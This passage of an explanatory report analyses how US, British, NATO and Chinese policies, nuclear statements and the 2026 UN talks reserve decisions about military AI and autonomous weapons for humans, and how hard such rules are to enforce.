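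The first of these changes would replace approval mode with veto mode if the person monitoring can stop the action in time. But "monitoring" could also describe a person who can only watch, and the passages Bloomberg quotes do not make clear which arrangement the doctrine describes.

The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise anyone to remove human approval now. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and pointed to its stronger guidance on reducing harm to civilians. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so it is hard to judge whether the passages Bloomberg quoted are typical of the whole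 document.

### The bill in Congress

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would turn some of these policies into law. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using it to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The military also could not use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

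The last provision would apply to planning software, which the directive leaves out, but it uses the directive's phrase without explaining it. A staff that spent an hour on each target would comply, but one that glanced through a ranked list could also claim to. A more useful law might require armed forces to record how long each review took and what the reviewer could see, since both affect how much judgement a person could have exercised.

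The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, along with details of its AI safety tests. However, a mistake like the one at Minab might not count as such an incident, because people ordered the strike and Maven does not fire weapons.

The bill had not reached the Senate floor in June, and Congress had still not settled the final text in October. If it passes, a defence secretary could no longer drop these rules by signing a memo. Horowitz, who was fairly relaxed about the directive's revision, thinks Congress could make a difference with a law on the human role in decisions to use force.

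### British and NATO policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy the British Ministry of Defence published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may provide this by supervising the weapon while it operates or by setting limits beforehand. The ministry also declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The government later rejected a House of Lords committee's recommendation that it adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, so it is difficult to hold ministers to the declaration.

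In 2024 the ministry added internal instructions that cover its use of AI generally, so they would apply to a British version of the convoy program even though it doesn't involve weapons. The British approach is broader than the American directive in this respect, but it leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

Ministers could loosen these rules without a vote in Parliament, because they are policies, not legislation. They might not even need to change the wording, because the 2022 policy accepts two forms of human involvement, and a force that stopped supervising a weapon and relied on limits set before launch would still provide one of them. Critics would have to show that the limits were inadequate for the place and the target, which is harder than showing that a rule was broken.

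NATO adopted six principles for the military use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. They apply to weapons and to decision support, including the alliance's own version of Maven, which it bought in 2025. The principles require clear human responsibility but do not list decisions that people must make themselves. Each member applies them through its own laws and procedures.

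These differences between members matter when they share software. If an analyst from one country accepts a target that the software proposed, and an aircraft from a second country is to attack it, the second country's officers may assume that the analyst has checked the intelligence, while the analyst assumes that they will check it again before the strike. Assigning the check to a named post would prevent this, but the principles are too general to do that.

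### Chinese writing on commanders and machines

Chinese military writers expect what they call intelligentised warfare, in which AI shapes most military activity. Some have predicted a battlefield "singularity", when machines make decisions too fast for people to keep up, which would make waiting for human approval a disadvantage.

More cautious commentaries in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, have argued that AI should assist commanders and not replace them. In this view, software can calculate and compare quickly, but people supply the creativity and have to answer for the result. The US Army's manual makes a similar distinction between the art of command and the science of control.

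China's armed forces have reasons to find both views attractive. They have not fought a major war since 1979, and their own publications have criticised officers for failing to judge a situation or make operational decisions. That makes a machine that advises commanders appealing, but inexperienced commanders are also less likely to notice when it is wrong. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the military is probably another reason for caution about machines that act alone.

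These articles are a debate among officers and scholars, and they do not show which permissions Chinese units give their software. China does not appear to have published a policy comparable to Directive 3000.09. Its papers for the UN talks describe unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features, including the lack of any human control throughout the operation and having no way to stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, an off switch would be enough to make it acceptable. Almost every system discussed here would then be acceptable, including Patriot in automatic mode.

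### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have been more willing to specify a decision that people should make. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control.

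The 2022 undertaking covers more of the decision process than the 2024 statement. Under the 2024 statement, a fully automatic system could detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a leader then made the choice. This would hold even if the leader had only six minutes and a single recommendation given with high confidence. The 2022 undertaking also covers actions "critical to informing" the decision, so it extends to the earlier stages, where a false alarm like that of 1983 would arise. However, the three governments did not specify which actions are critical.

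Neither text is a treaty, and no inspector checks compliance with either. A government might allow outsiders to count its missiles but would hardly let them examine its warning software, since an enemy could use what they learned. The statements still give officials a reason to object when somebody proposes automating part of the process, and national leaders give up little by making them because they have their own reasons to keep the decision. The prohibition in the Senate bill would be legally binding, but only on the United States, and like the 2024 statement it concerns the decision itself.

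### Ten years of talks at the United Nations

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of the mandate recorded by the United Nations (2025). "Instrument" was a convenient word because it could mean anything from a treaty to a list of good practices. The experts met for 30 days in all and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair presented it at a preparatory meeting the following week, of which there is an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting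 Parties to the Convention*. By his account, the agreed elements include:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- a statement that the law of armed conflict applies to them
- a requirement of control and human judgement, to make sure that their use complies with that law
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, including a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects
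- measures on responsibility and accountability

An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. States could have kept a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. Using such weapons would be illegal in any case, so in practice the draft would have added limits on making, storing and selling them.

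The final version also changed the draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" describes both nouns in the draft but might describe only the judgement in the final version, so a reader could conclude that a machine may exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

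Delegates at the preparatory meeting already disagreed about what should come next. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. It wanted to negotiate a binding protocol at once, partly to avoid differing national interpretations. Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide its form. Britain and China welcomed the report and wanted to continue under the convention, and neither called for a binding treaty in its statement.

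### The November 2026 conference

The parties met in Geneva for a week in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Delegates argued over a few words through the last night, and the conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

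The parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), so the mandate uses another term, which press reports give as "elaborate" or "develop". Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

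This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate because the experts now have to produce an instrument, rather than formulate elements that one might contain. But the parties left the instrument's legal force open in both mandates, and a group that works by consensus could spend the two years on that question alone.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). In October, 163 states, some of them outside the convention, had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. If all 100 supporters were parties to the convention, they would make up more than three-quarters of its 128 parties, but a single objection could still block the rules.

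The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no immediate mandate for a binding treaty. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

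Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, where no opponent would have a veto. Other groups of states did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear standard and pressure manufacturers, but it would not bind several of the countries most likely to build such weapons. Staying within the convention keeps those countries in the negotiations but lets each of them weaken the text.

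### Coverage and enforcement

The texts differ most in whether they apply to advisory software and in who could act if somebody ignored them.

| Text | Systems covered | What it reserves for people | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force, but no specific decision to attack | Tests, legal reviews and senior approval inside the Pentagon |
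| US targeting doctrine (2026), as reported | The choice of targets, with or without AI | Commanders' responsibility for priorities, effects and timing | The chain of command |
| US Senate defence bill | AI in nuclear decisions and attack planning, and tests of autonomous weapons | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and "appropriate" judgement in planning attacks | Federal law and reports to Congress, if it passes |
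| British policy (2022 and 2024) | All of the ministry's AI, with a separate standard for weapons | Involvement suited to the context when weapons select and attack targets | Internal instructions |
| NATO principles (2021) | All military AI | Clear human responsibility, but no specific decision | Each member's own procedures |
| China's papers for the UN talks | Autonomous weapons, with a narrow unacceptable class | Some human control, or the ability to stop the weapon | None |
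| Nuclear statements (2022 and 2024) | Nuclear command | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and in the 2022 text the actions critical to informing it | None |
| Elements agreed at the UN (2026) | Lethal autonomous weapons | Control and human judgement over the weapon's use | None so far |

Even a strong treaty from the UN talks would not cover most of the systems now in heavy use. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper calling for negotiations, cites reports that link military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. But the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets themselves, while Maven, Gospel and Lavender propose targets for people to approve. A treaty on such weapons could even increase reliance on hurried approval, because adding a person who clicks "approve" might be enough to exempt a system.

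Enforcement would also be difficult because outsiders often cannot tell from a weapon or its wreckage what part a person played. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have been used autonomously in Libya. Its manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian drone, as autonomous, and according to Just Security, it can select and attack targets without a radio link. In both cases the important evidence is in the drone's software settings and its operator's orders. An instrument could require states to keep signed records of who set each weapon's limits and who approved each attack. Such records would help a government investigate its own forces, but another country could verify compliance only if that government agreed to show them.
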